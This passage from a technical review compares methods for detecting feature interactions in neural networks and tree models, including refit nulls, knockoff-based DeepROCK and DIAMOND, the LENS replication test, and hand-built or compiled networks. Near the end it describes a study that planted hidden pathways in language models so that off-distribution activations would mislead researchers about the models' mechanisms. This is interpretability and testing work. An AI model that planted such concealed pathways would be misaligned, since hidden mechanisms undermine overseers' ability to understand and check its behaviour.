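For two independent features, this is the interaction energy Δ. If each feature is present half of the time and I = 3, the interaction moves each of the four outputs by 0.75, so the difference is 0.75², or about 0.56. The covariance is an average over rows, so we can estimate a standard error from a test set and compute a p-value from a normal curve.

In simulations with linear models, the false positive rate stayed near 5% even when the features had a correlation of 0.75. But in the reported example, the fitted model contained no interaction terms for the tested features, so it could not have learned a false interaction. With random forests and dependent features, the false positive rate rose slightly as the sample size grew when the test covered two or three features at once. A few hundred rows were enough for the test to detect the simulated interactions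 in the random forests 80% of the time.

The standard error measures variation between test rows for one fixed model and leaves out the variation between training samples, which a refit null captures. If a network has learned a false interaction, however small, a large enough test set will make it significant. Welchowski and Edelmann's proof rules this out by assuming that the false part of f − g shrinks quickly compared with the size of the test set. They expect this to hold for most models if the training set grows faster than the test set. The DNA simulation had more test sequences than training sequences, so it does not resemble that case.

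A second version of the test checks whether f predicts the labels with a smaller squared error than g. Its false positive rate was slightly below 5% when Welchowski and Edelmann fitted flexible curves with pairwise interactions to additive data. This version has the same weakness as the loss-based test for the DNA networks, because an interaction that corrects a wrong main effect also reduces the error.

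## Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs and independent replication

A refit null requires training a new network on every null dataset. Knockoffs avoid this by putting the null into the training data. The analyst creates a synthetic copy of each feature that cannot help predict the label, trains a single network on the features and copies together, and checks how high the copies score. *Gradient boosting with knockoff filters* traces the method to a 2015 paper by Barber and Candès, which covered linear models with more rows than features. A 2018 extension allows any relation between features and label, but it requires knowing how the features are distributed.

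### How the copies are made

Knockoff copies must meet two conditions. First, given the real features, they must carry no further information about the label. Generating them without using the labels ensures this. Second, swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. For example, the copy of x2 must have the same correlation with x1 as x2 does.

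The swapping condition matters when features are correlated. Suppose only x1 affects the label, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. A network may partly rely on x2 in place of x1. The copy of x2 also has a correlation of 0.9 with x1, so the network is just as likely to rely on the copy. The two therefore get similar scores. A shuffled version of x2 would have no correlation with x1. The network would not rely on it, so x2 would wrongly seem important by comparison.

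For normally distributed features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, there is a formula. Given a row x, one draws its copies from a normal distribution with

mean x − SΣ⁻¹x and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S,

where S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Each copy then has the same covariance with the other features as its original has, but its covariance with the original itself is lower than the original's variance by the corresponding entry s of S. A larger s makes a feature easier to tell apart from its copy, but correlations between features limit it. For two features with variance 1, correlation r and the same s, the largest possible s is 2(1 − r). At r = 0.5, s can be 1, so a copy can be uncorrelated with its original. At r = 0.9, s can be at most 0.2, so each copy has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. The network can then use either almost interchangeably, and the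 method loses power.

Real features are often not normally distributed, so researchers usually train a generative model to produce the copies. Poor copies can raise the false discovery rate far above its target. *Network knockoffs* (2026) gives an example from network data, such as links between people. A standard approximation produced a mean false discovery rate above 0.5, although the target was 0.1. Copies designed for network data lowered it to 0.12 or 0.06, depending on the regression. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists unknown or misspecified feature distributions as a current research direction.

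### From copies to a threshold

For single features, one subtracts the importance of the copy from that of the original and calls the result W. If a feature is irrelevant, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have W ≥ t. The method selects all features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

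where q is the target false discovery rate. If 20 features have W ≥ t and one has W ≤ −t, the estimate is 2/20, or 0.1. Because of the added 1, a list at q = 0.2 must contain at least five features.

The copies provide many more comparisons for pairs than for single features. With 50 features and 50 copies, there are 4,900 pairs, excluding each feature's pairing with its own copy. Of these, 1,225 consist of two real features, 2,450 of a real feature and a copy, and 1,225 of two copies. A pair that includes a copy cannot interact in the data because the copy has no effect on the label. Any interaction score it gets is therefore an error, and these errors form the null distribution.

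DeepROCK and DIAMOND, the two knockoff methods for interactions described below, estimate the number of false pairs with a rule from protein chemistry, where researchers use decoys to find false matches between linked peptides. Let K be the number of pairs above the threshold that contain at least one copy, and KK the number that contain two. The rule counts two groups of false pairs:

- If one feature in the pair is relevant, the irrelevant one is equally likely to be real or a copy. Each pair with a copy therefore stands for one false pair of real features.
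- If neither is relevant, the combinations real-real, real-copy, copy-real and copy-copy are equally likely. Three pairs with copies therefore stand for one false pair of real features.

In the group without relevant features, a third of the pairs with copies consist of two copies, so this group contributes 3KK pairs to K and the other group contributes K − 3KK. The estimated number of false pairs is

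(K − 3KK) + 3KK/3 = K − 2KK.

DIAMOND divides K − 2KK by O, the number of pairs of real features above the threshold, and uses the lowest threshold at which this ratio is at most q. With K = 12, KK = 3 and O = 40, the estimated false discovery rate is 6/40, or 0.15. DeepROCK divides by all pairs above the threshold, including those with copies, which gives a more lenient estimate of 6/52, or about 0.12.

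The rule leaves out pairs of features that are both relevant but don't interact. No pair containing a knockoff copy resembles them, because a copy has no main effect. This hardly matters for linked peptides, since two correctly identified peptides make a correct match. But such pairs are the hardest case for interactions, as the DNA networks showed.

The rule also lacks the added 1, so if no pair containing a copy exceeds the threshold, the estimate is zero and the method can report a single pair at any target rate.

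### DeepROCK

*DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) applied knockoffs to interactions in neural networks. Each feature shares an input unit with its knockoff copy. The two have separate weights that start out equal, and later layers receive only the weighted sum. The feature and its copy therefore compete during training, and this competition greatly increased the share of real interactions that the method found.

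Chen and colleagues tried two interaction scores, one computed from the weights, similar to NID, and one similar to Integrated Hessians, averaged over many baselines. With both scores, the false discovery rate exceeded the target. They suggest that a pair of individually important features scores higher than a random pair, even if neither pair interacts. This fits the earlier finding that a network's false interactions grow with the main effects. A pair that includes a knockoff copy contains at most one main effect, so its score is too low to serve as a null for two features that both have main effects. Knockoffs therefore share part of the weakness of a shuffle null.

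DeepROCK therefore calibrates each score by dividing it by the geometric mean of the two features' individual importances:

calibrated score = |s(i, j)| / √(|s(i)| × |s(j)|).

Suppose two features, each with an importance of 100, do not interact but get a pair score of 5. Their calibrated score is 5/100 = 0.05. If one of them gets a score of 0.5 with a copy whose importance is 1, the calibrated score for that pair is also 0.05 (0.5/10). The calibrated scores are equal even though the raw scores differ by a factor of ten, so the pair with the copy is now a fair comparison.

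The division can also distort the ranking, as the division in H² does. Two copies with an importance of 0.01 each and a pair score of 0.001 get a calibrated score of 0.1, while a real interaction with a score of 8 between the two important features gets only 0.08.

The simulations used the ten functions F1 to F10 from the NID benchmark, with 30 features, ten of which affected the label. Each dataset had 20,000 rows, half for training, and there were 20 repetitions per function. Without calibration, the method found nearly all the real interactions but did not keep the false discovery rate at the 20% target. With calibration, the rate stayed far below 20%. Calibration barely lowered the AUC of the pair ranking, except on F7 with the weight-based score.

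The error rate is much harder to check on real data. DeepROCK predicted the activity of 7,809 DNA sequences from fruit fly embryos, using measurements of protein binding and chemical modifications. At a target error rate of 10%, it reported 17 interactions between proteins with one score and 14 with the other. A list of known physical interactions contained nine of the 17 and seven of the 14, and another database contained three and four of the rest. The remaining five and three have no direct support. That is more than a 10% error rate would suggest, but the lists are incomplete. Conversely, a physical interaction between two proteins does not prove that their effects on DNA activity are non-additive.

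### DIAMOND

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, extended the approach to transformers, boosted trees and other kinds of model. They found the same bias towards pairs of individually important features in many interaction scores. Their method, DIAMOND, corrects for it by subtraction. It fits the scores of all pairs, including those with copies, as

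score of i and j = g(importance of i) + h(importance of j) + feature biases + remainder,

where g and h are flexible curves. The remainder becomes the new interaction score. The fit works because most pairs do not interact, so it mainly captures the scores that individual importance produces. If the fit predicts a score of 5 for two important features, a pair that scores 5 keeps a remainder of 0, and one that scores 12 keeps 7.

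Subtraction avoids dividing by tiny importances, but it can only remove what the two features contribute separately. Suppose x6 and x7 do not interact, but a model's errors give the pair a score of 5, while each scores about 0 with every other feature and knockoff copy. The fit then predicts about 0 for the pair, so subtracting that prediction leaves almost all of the 5.

In simulations with the same ten functions and a 20% target, DIAMOND kept the false discovery rate below the target for every kind of model, but only when it included the subtraction. It found the most interactions with fully connected networks and transformers, and fewer with convolutional networks, which suit images better than tables. Three alternatives failed to control the rate, including two that combined permutation p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg or Benjamini-Yekutieli correction.

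Chen and colleagues also tested DIAMOND with copies meant to be invalid, which they made by shuffling each feature separately. The false discovery rate stayed below the target, and they conclude that the method tolerates poor copies. But the features in these simulations are independent of each other, so the shuffled copies are correctly uncorrelated and meet both conditions for valid copies almost exactly. A meaningful test would need correlated features.

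All ten functions also contain real interactions. The simulations for DeepROCK and DIAMOND therefore don't show what happens when there are none to find.

### Two models trained on separate data

LENS, the selection method of Gao and Sun, splits the rows into three equal parts. It trains one model on the first part and another of the same kind on the second, and keeps the third for testing. An interaction in the data should appear in both models, while a pattern that one model learned from noise is unlikely to appear in the other. The method needs neither knockoff copies nor a model of how the features are distributed.

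For each pair of features, LENS computes the partial-dependence surface on a grid, with 12 values per feature in the simulations. It then removes the main effects, as for H². The pair's strength is the root mean square of the residuals, which equals the square root of the interaction energy.

LENS then compares the residual tables of the two models cell by cell. If r is the table of the first model and h that of the second, the replication ratio is

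θ = (average of r × h) / (average of r²).

In the earlier table with outputs 100, 90 and 70 in one column and 120, 110 and 130 in the other, the residuals in the second column are −6.7, −6.7 and 13.3. The first column has the same residuals with opposite signs. If the second model's residuals in the second column are −5, −5 and 10, θ is 0.75. If they are instead 10, −10 and 0, θ is 0, although the second model's interaction is almost as strong as the first's.

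The energy of a single model is an average of squares, so noise always increases it. The product r × h can be positive or negative, and because the two models were trained on separate rows, their random errors are independent and add nothing to it on average.

Multiplying θ by the pair's strength gives the reproduced strength, which LENS requires to be significantly larger than each of these limits:

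- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model
- a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs in the first model
- 2% of the standard deviation of the first model's predictions, the strength floor

Each row in the third part provides a separate estimate of θ. LENS uses the mean and spread of these estimates to compute a p-value for each pair from a normal curve, then applies one Benjamini-Yekutieli correction at the 5% level to all pairs. Because the p-values come from test rows, they can be tiny without any refits. Testing 1,225 pairs took about four minutes on a graphics processor, while Gao and Sun estimated that refitting would take five days on the same processor.

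An example with 678,013 French motor insurance policies shows the effect of the comparison. In one split, the strongest interaction was between the car's age and brand, with a strength of 0.151 on the scale of the log claim rate. The second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between the car's age and the region ranked fifth out of 36, with a strength of 0.060, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Both models had learned regional corrections of similar size for new cars, but mostly for different regions. LENS kept the interaction between age and brand and rejected the one between age and region, while simply keeping the five strongest interactions would have included both.

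Over five such splits, LENS kept 12 pairs on average. Adding them to an additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding all 36.

### How LENS and DIAMOND compare

Gao and Sun ran DIAMOND's official code on their additive formula, on the positive control with three added interactions, and on F1 to F10. The first two had 50 features. In the table, "false share" is the average false discovery proportion, and "found" is the share of real interactions that DIAMOND reported. DIAMOND's target for the false share was 20%.

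| Method and model | Additive: runs with any pair | Positive control: false share | Positive control: found | F1–F10: false share | F1–F10: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 90% | 18% | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| DIAMOND, network | 65% | 14% | 93% | 10% | 29% |
| LENS, boosted trees | 10% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| LENS, network | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 66% |

DIAMOND stayed within its target false discovery rate on F1 to F10, as its developers had reported, and on the positive control, but far exceeded it on additive data. When no pairs interact, every reported pair is false, so the false discovery proportion is 1 whether the list contains one pair or 600. The average of this proportion over many runs is therefore the share of runs that report any pairs, which should be at most 20% for a 20% target.

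This strict measure does not account for how many pairs a method reports. On additive data, DIAMOND reported an average of 2.6 pairs per run with trees and 1.8 with networks, while one version of iLOCO reported 610, and all of these lists count as 100% false. But the measure does not fully explain why DIAMOND's results were worse on additive data than on F1 to F10. Its lists for F1 to F10 contained about three pairs, of which 7% to 10% were false, whereas its lists for additive data were almost as long and contained only false pairs.

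Nearly all the false pairs with tree models consisted of two features with main effects. Gao and Sun explain that the models spread a little of the curves sin(x6) and 0.5x7² over the pair x6 and x7. No pair with a copy contains both curves, so none scores as high. The counting rule leaves out this case, and the subtraction may fail to correct it.

The missing 1 probably contributes. Lowering DIAMOND's target from 20% to 5% left the results on the additive formula unchanged, which is expected if no pair with a copy exceeds the threshold, because the estimate is then zero. With the added 1, a list would need at least five pairs at a 20% target and at least 20 pairs at 5%. This would rule out lists of two or three false pairs, but it would also prevent DIAMOND from reporting only the three real interactions in the positive control.

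Gao and Sun, who developed LENS, ran the comparison themselves and designed the additive data. As of October 2026, DIAMOND's developers do not seem to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison independently. Each figure for the additive data comes from 20 runs, so DIAMOND's 65% represents 13 runs (95% confidence interval roughly 41% to 85%) and LENS's 10% represents two (about 1% to 32%). The difference is still too large to attribute to chance, and it remained when DIAMOND used the same tree settings as LENS (85% of runs).

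The two methods also define false discoveries differently. DIAMOND aims to control false discoveries about the data, whereas Gao and Sun prove that LENS controls false discoveries about replication, given enough test rows. They count an interaction as real if the same learning algorithm finds it again in new data at a sufficient strength, even if the generating function lacks it. The proof therefore does not guarantee the low error rates on additive data, which depend on the size of the models' shared errors.

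### Why replication alone fails

Training on separate rows makes random errors independent, but two models of the same kind can still share systematic errors. The decision tree from the beginning, which has an interaction of 3 although the data are additive, makes the same error on every sample. Two such trees agree perfectly, so θ is 1.

The replication ratio also does not measure the size of the residuals. If both models have residuals of 0.001 and −0.001 in the same cells, θ is 1, just as it would be for residuals of 10 and −10. Gao and Sun prove that a rule based on θ alone can keep shared patterns however weak they are. More training data makes the patterns smaller but does not necessarily shorten the list of patterns the rule keeps.

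The first two limits in LENS do not solve this problem, because they compare a pair only with itself and with the other pairs. When no pair has a real interaction, all the strengths are small and the limits shrink with them. Without the strength floor, LENS with networks kept an average of 16, 146 and 403 false pairs on the additive formula with 10, 30 and 50 features, about a third of all pairs in each case. Networks produce smooth surfaces, so two networks tend to make very similar errors. With trees, LENS kept 17 false pairs at 50 features.

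On F1 to F10, the same rule with networks was almost perfect, with 2% false pairs, because real interactions raised the typical strength. A benchmark that always contains interactions would therefore not have revealed the failure.

The false pairs were easy to recognize because they were weak. In the additive data, their median reproduced strength was 0.16% of the spread of the predictions for networks and 0.08% for trees. The real pairs in the positive control had a median of 24%. A floor of 2% removed 99% of the false pairs.

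The second model is still necessary when the floor is used. Gao and Sun applied the floor to a single tree model and got about three false pairs in every additive run. Requiring the pair's strength to exceed the floor in both models, without comparing their patterns, also gave false pairs in every run. Tree models fitted to noise can give a pair similar strength but differ in which cells are high or low.

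The 5% significance level had little effect on what LENS reports, which depends mainly on the floor. Varying the level from 1% to 20% changed none of the lists on simulated data, because thousands of test rows made the standard errors very small and most pairs lay far above or below the limits.

### What the floor gives up

The floor excludes real interactions that move the output by less than 2% of its spread, including the 40 weak pairs in F1 to F10 described earlier. The next table shows other choices of floor. The false pairs come from both additive designs, with independent and with correlated features. The last two columns cover only the 64 stronger pairs in F1 to F10.

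| Floor | Additive runs with a false pair, trees | Additive runs with a false pair, networks | Stronger pairs found, trees | Stronger pairs found, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 33% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 6% | 7% | 91% | 100% |
| 3% | 0% | 2% | 82% | 88% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 70% |

Gao and Sun chose the 2% floor on interaction strength using three random seeds that they left out of the results. New seeds change the sample but not the generating function, so other additive functions could need a different floor. The comparison with DIAMOND also depends on the floor. Without it, LENS returned longer lists of false interactions than DIAMOND on the additive formula with 50 features. DIAMOND has no such floor, and Gao and Sun do not report how it would perform with one.

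Since the floor is a share of the total spread, it depends on main effects unrelated to the interaction. In the earlier function 10x1 + x1x2, where each feature is 1 or −1, the interaction has a strength of 1 and the floor is about 0.2. If the first term were 60x1, the floor would rise to 1.2 and LENS would drop the same interaction. A floor in the units of the application avoids this. Gao and Sun suggest a floor of 0.01 on the log claim rate for a motor tariff, which excludes interactions that change claims by less than about 1%.

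On real data, the floor was most useful where interactions were weak. Gao and Sun applied LENS to two credit datasets with 23 features, on which the tree model predicted no better than an additive model. Of the 253 pairs, LENS kept an average of two on one dataset and five on the other, and adding them left the test loss unchanged or slightly lower. Without the floor, it kept 23 and 35 pairs, and the loss rose. But even the short lists varied greatly when Gao and Sun split the data differently. Of the pairs that appeared in either of two splits' lists, an average of only 5% appeared in both on one dataset and 21% on the other. Passing one replication test is therefore weak evidence that a pair will pass the next.

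Splitting the data also reduces sensitivity, because each model trains on only a third of the rows. On the insurance data, LENS kept 12 pairs with about 184,000 policies per model but fewer than seven with 20,000.

The floor cannot remove a large shared error. The outputs of the decision tree above are 11.5, 14, 11.5 and 17. If all four cases are equally common, the false interaction has a strength of 0.75, while 2% of the spread is 0.05. LENS would therefore report this interaction, although the generating function is additive. An additive refit null could reveal the error, and training the second model with a different algorithm might too. Gao and Sun discuss the second option but have not tested it. They expect that it would also reject real interactions that only one of the two algorithms can learn.

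## Testing whether a score reflects what the network computes

The decision tree does compute the interaction, so reporting it is correct as a claim about the tree, though not as a claim about the data. A score can also be wrong about the model itself. More training data may remove an interaction that a network has wrongly learned, but it cannot fix a flaw in how the score is calculated from the network.

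### Learning error and attribution error

The difference between a score and the interaction in the data has two parts:

score − interaction in the data = (interaction in the model − interaction in the data) + (score − interaction in the model).

The first bracket is the learning error, and the second is the attribution error. The table applies this to three earlier examples.

| Model and score | In the data | In the model | Score | Learning error | Attribution error |
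|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, two-by-two contrast | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Network with the same outputs, mixed second derivative | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| x1 + x2 with correlation 0.9, conditional expectations | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |

The subtraction makes sense only for scores on the same scale as the contrast, which excludes Integrated Hessians, for example. But for an additive model, the correct value is 0 on any of these scales.

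When data are simulated from a known function, we know which interactions the data contain but not which ones the network has learned. If a network trained on additive data gets an interaction score of 3, the network may have learned an interaction, or the score may be wrong. High accuracy does not show which explanation is right, because a network can be accurate without computing the function that generated the data. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, was accurate even though it ignored the centre of each image.

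Applying the score to the generating function itself, instead of a trained model, removes the learning error. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, ran each experiment on both the generating function and models fitted to data. The tested method computes a two-by-two contrast between one feature and all the others together. On the generating functions, it found no false interactions, and its values had a correlation of 0.99 with those derived from the formulas. On the fitted models, 86% to 91% of its top-ranked pairs were correct, compared with 91% to 95% for established interaction indices. These percentages reflect errors in the models as well as in the methods.

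Different rules can produce the same correct score, so the score alone may not show which kind of rule the model follows. Oh gives the example of an OR function with both features on and an AND function with one feature off. The contrast for OR, with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The contrast for AND, with input (1, 0) and reference (0, 1), is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. Either feature alone is enough for OR to output 1, while the missing feature in AND keeps the output at 0 even though the other is present.

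Scores that need a network's weights, such as NID, cannot be tested on formulas. Formulas also lack the folds of a ReLU network, and those folds caused the error in the table's second row. Testing these scores requires networks whose interactions are known.

### Networks that are additive by construction

In one kind of network, each feature has its own subnetwork, and the output is the sum of the subnetworks' outputs. The features cannot interact in this sum, even if training fits the subnetworks poorly, so any nonzero interaction score is an attribution error. This applies only to the sum, so if the network converts the sum into a probability, one has to compute the score before the conversion.

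Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used such networks to test attributions for single features. They read the true contributions from the subnetworks and measured each method's error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the attributions are proportional to the true contributions and 1 when the two are at right angles. For a network trained on Boston house prices, the error was 0.001 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing absent features with values from other rows. It was 0.209 for SHAPR, a variant that accounts for correlations between features, and 0.182 for LIME, which fits a linear model around each input. SHAPR's error is consistent with the earlier example, in which conditional expectations gave an additive function a nonzero interaction score.

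Some of Carmichael and Scheirer's subnetworks took several features as input, so some of their models had interactions. On 2,000 randomly generated formulas, the errors of all the methods grew with the number of features and interactions.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that several Shapley interaction indices of order n exactly recover a model that is a sum of terms with at most n features each. The pair scores for an additive network must therefore be zero. This result depends on how one represents absent features. It holds when they are set to fixed reference values, so a nonzero pair score in that case points to an error in the software or the approximation.

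A network with a separate subnetwork for each feature is too easy a test for some scores. NID gives every pair a score of zero because no hidden unit receives more than one feature. Integrated Hessians also gives every pair zero, because the output is still a sum of single-feature functions after softplus replaces ReLU. But both methods gave nonzero scores to the pair in ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10), which is additive when both inputs are between −5 and 5. Adding this unit to the network makes the test harder without creating an interaction in that range. An added subnetwork that computes a known interaction, such as 0.5x1x2, can serve as a positive control.

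### Networks with hand-set or compiled weights

In AttributionLab, Zhang and colleagues set all the weights by hand. Their main network has to identify which colour covers the most pixels in an image with patches of several colours on a plain background. It resembles an ordinary image classifier in size, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters.

The first layers detect colours. For each target colour, three groups of units check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values match, and each outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The detector then computes

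ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2),

which is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the detected pixels of each colour. The counts are the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues tested only single-feature attributions, but their design also determines which features interact. Pixels do not interact in the counts, because each target pixel adds 1 whatever the others contain. The colour values within a pixel interact. When blue matches, the detector outputs 1 only if red and green both match, so the contrast for red and green is 1, and when blue does not match, the contrast is 0. Pairs of pixels could therefore serve as a negative control for interaction scores, and pairs of colour values within a pixel as a positive control.

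The single-feature results depended strongly on the reference. Integrated gradients and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in output, passed the test when the reference was the true background colour (20, 20, 20) but failed when it was black (0, 0, 0), a common default that is only slightly darker. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for networks, found the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong. Interaction scores may be at least as sensitive to the reference, because three of the four outputs in the contrast depend on it.

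Weights have also been set by hand in networks for text. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four such recurrent networks, which classify strings of symbols perfectly using known strategies. All five attribution methods in the study failed to produce the expected explanations.

Setting weights by hand is laborious, so Lindner and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 such programs and their compiled networks in *TracrBench*. They had hoped to generate the programs with language models, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, and people had to write the rest.

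A method that fails on such a network is not reliable for every network of that type. Passing is weaker evidence, because the weights differ from those that training produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on Tracr's networks may not generalise to trained ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a compromise in which researchers train an ordinary network but force it to adopt a mechanism they chose in advance.

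### Tasks with a known rule

Researchers can also train a network normally on a task that it can solve only by following a known rule. Jumelet and Zuidema compared interaction methods this way in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023). They trained small recurrent networks to distinguish well-formed strings from corrupted ones until the networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test data.

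In their simplest language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are identical. Each corrupted string differs from a well-formed one in one of these two symbols, so a network must use both to reach 100% accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' images, by contrast, the objects at the edge were enough on their own.

The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as ([]), and each corrupted string has one wrong bracket. Jumelet and Zuidema measured how highly each method ranked the interaction between a bracket and its partner. A value of 1 means the partner always ranked first, and random scores give about 0.5. The table shows the results for different references. Jumelet and Zuidema did not combine Integrated Hessians with the three kinds of random replacement.

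| Replacement for absent brackets | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Brackets drawn separately | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |
| Brackets drawn jointly | 0.92 | 0.95 | – |
| Brackets drawn to fit those still present | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| The same bracket of the other type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

With a zero vector, the Shapley indices were barely better than chance on the same network. A zero vector is not a symbol of the language, so training never determined how the network should respond to it. Swapping a round bracket for a square one works well because changing one bracket of a matching pair makes the string ill-formed, and changing the other as well makes it well-formed again. For a network that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for others, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

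Brackets that don't match can also interact. For the string ([]) and the same ideal network, the Shapley interaction index is 4/3 for each matching pair and 1/3 for every other pair. The 1/3 is correct because the string is well-formed only if both pairs match, so the effect of breaking one pair depends on whether the other is intact. The grammar shows which brackets belong together, but finding the correct scores requires evaluating the rule as a function.

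Because the study measures only ranks, it does not show whether a method gives non-interacting features a score of zero. Group ablation, one of the best methods, subtracts the output without two features from the output with them. It ranked matching brackets perfectly with the swapped reference, but it would give an additive pair the sum of both main effects. In the first language, every symbol after the second symbol is irrelevant, so no pair consists of two important features that do not interact.

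Perfect accuracy on the test data also does not show whether the networks follow the rule on strings with several wrong brackets. The corrupted strings in the data had only one wrong bracket each, but computing the Shapley indices also requires running the networks on strings with several.

The choice of reference did not carry over to natural language. Jumelet and Zuidema applied the same methods to RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked how highly each method ranked the interaction between a word and the word it depends on grammatically. The zero vector was among the best references. With it, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 to 0.71 with randomly drawn words. Since nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses, low scores may mean that the methods fail or that the network relies little on these dependencies.

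### When correlated features share an interaction

In one of their designs, Gao and Sun generated labels from a few small main effects and an interaction between x0 and x1. Features x2 and x3 were noisy copies of x0 and x1, with a correlation of 0.9, and did not affect the labels. Three pairs can therefore act as proxies for the true one: x0 with x3, x2 with x1, and x2 with x3.

With tree models, LENS returned the true pair and two proxies in 19 of 20 runs, so two of the three pairs in a typical list did not interact in the data. With networks, it returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. The proxies are useful for prediction because their products correlate with x0x1. If x0 and x1 are independent, the correlation is 0.9 for x2x1 and 0.81 for x2x3. The tree models represented part of the interaction through these pairs, at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, and did so again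 on new data.

The fitted trees use the proxy interactions, although the function that generated the data does not contain them. Judging the scores against that function would count correct scores as attribution errors. A researcher who sees the proxies in two independently trained models could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the data contain three interactions.

A higher strength floor does not solve the problem. A floor of 10% removed almost all the proxies from the trees' lists, but also removed 84% of the stronger pairs in F1 to F10. The networks used the proxies too, but more weakly. Lowering the floor from 2% to 1% raised the share of false pairs in their lists from 3% to 36%. DIAMOND had more trouble with the true pair, which it missed in 45% of runs with trees and 80% with networks.

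### Inputs that never occur

To show that a tree model uses the pair x2 and x1, one has to change x2 while holding its near-copy x0 fixed. As noted earlier, an interaction measured on such unusual inputs may never affect a real prediction. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and a network computes

f = x1 + x2 + 5 × ReLU(x1 − x2 − 3).

The last term is nonzero only if x1 exceeds x2 by more than 3, which is about 6.7 standard deviations of the difference, so the network is practically always additive on real data. But with input (2, 2) and reference (−2, −2), the contrast also uses the input (2, −2), where the last term is 5. The contrast is therefore 4 − 5 − 0 − 4 = −5.

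Zhang and colleagues measured how much such responses can distort results. They added channels to their hand-set network that respond to any colour outside the dataset and feed into the counting layers at random. They then ranked attribution methods with a common test that inserts pixels in order of their attributed importance and records the output. Adding the channels reduced the correlation between this ranking and the one based on the known truth from 0.42 to 0.02. For two similar tests, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47 and from 0.81 to 0.65.

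Gao and Sun's results also fit the objection. On additive data, LENS with networks returned a false pair in none of 60 runs with independent features but in nine of 60 with correlated ones. They explain that the data don't constrain a model's predictions for feature combinations that never occur in them, and that two models of the same kind tend to extrapolate in similar ways. The independent and correlated designs also differ in their main effects, so extrapolation may not be the only cause.

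One reply is that unusual inputs are legitimate if the claim is about the network's function. Chen and colleagues call this being true to the model, as opposed to being true to the data. The distinction matters if the network will later be used on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that an ablation lowering accuracy on familiar data by 0.6% on average had large effects on unfamiliar data. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. An interaction that is absent on familiar inputs may therefore appear on others.

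Conditional expectations avoid most unrealistic inputs, but they let correlations between features affect the score, as shown earlier. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional expectations also require an additional model of how the features are related.

A simpler solution for numerical features is to use a nearer reference. In the example, moving the reference from (−2, −2) to (1, 1) keeps the two features within 1 of each other, as is common in the data. The contrast is then 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0. However, short steps can miss an interaction that appears only over longer distances.

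*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes the stricter condition that an ablation is valid only if training prepared the network for it. For example, if the ablation masks words, the network must have been trained on masked text. This cannot help with a network that is already trained, and training with masking may change the interactions the network learns. Masking random inputs is a form of dropout, and Lengerich and colleagues showed that dropout makes a network learn interactions more slowly.

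Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether a network's response to an unusual state misleads researchers, using four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They first planted extra pathways in the models, most of them built from ReLU units with thresholds just above the highest value in any normal prompt, like the last term in the example. They then changed the models' internal activations instead of their inputs, for example to make a model treat a singular subject as plural. Switching the pathways off showed which changes had succeeded only because of them.

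On a pronoun task, distance to the nearest normal activation did not identify these cases. Its AUC was only 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting later units to their range in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much the output changed. This test's AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. When only the combination of values was abnormal, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

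In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful changes relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of change on a grammar task. Liu and Chen optimised that change to produce the desired answer while keeping it away from the directions the model mainly uses. An interaction contrast involves no such search, so it is probably less likely to activate an unused pathway. But one abnormal response among its three ablated outputs is enough to create an interaction, as the example with −5 shows.

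## Measuring interactions between internal features

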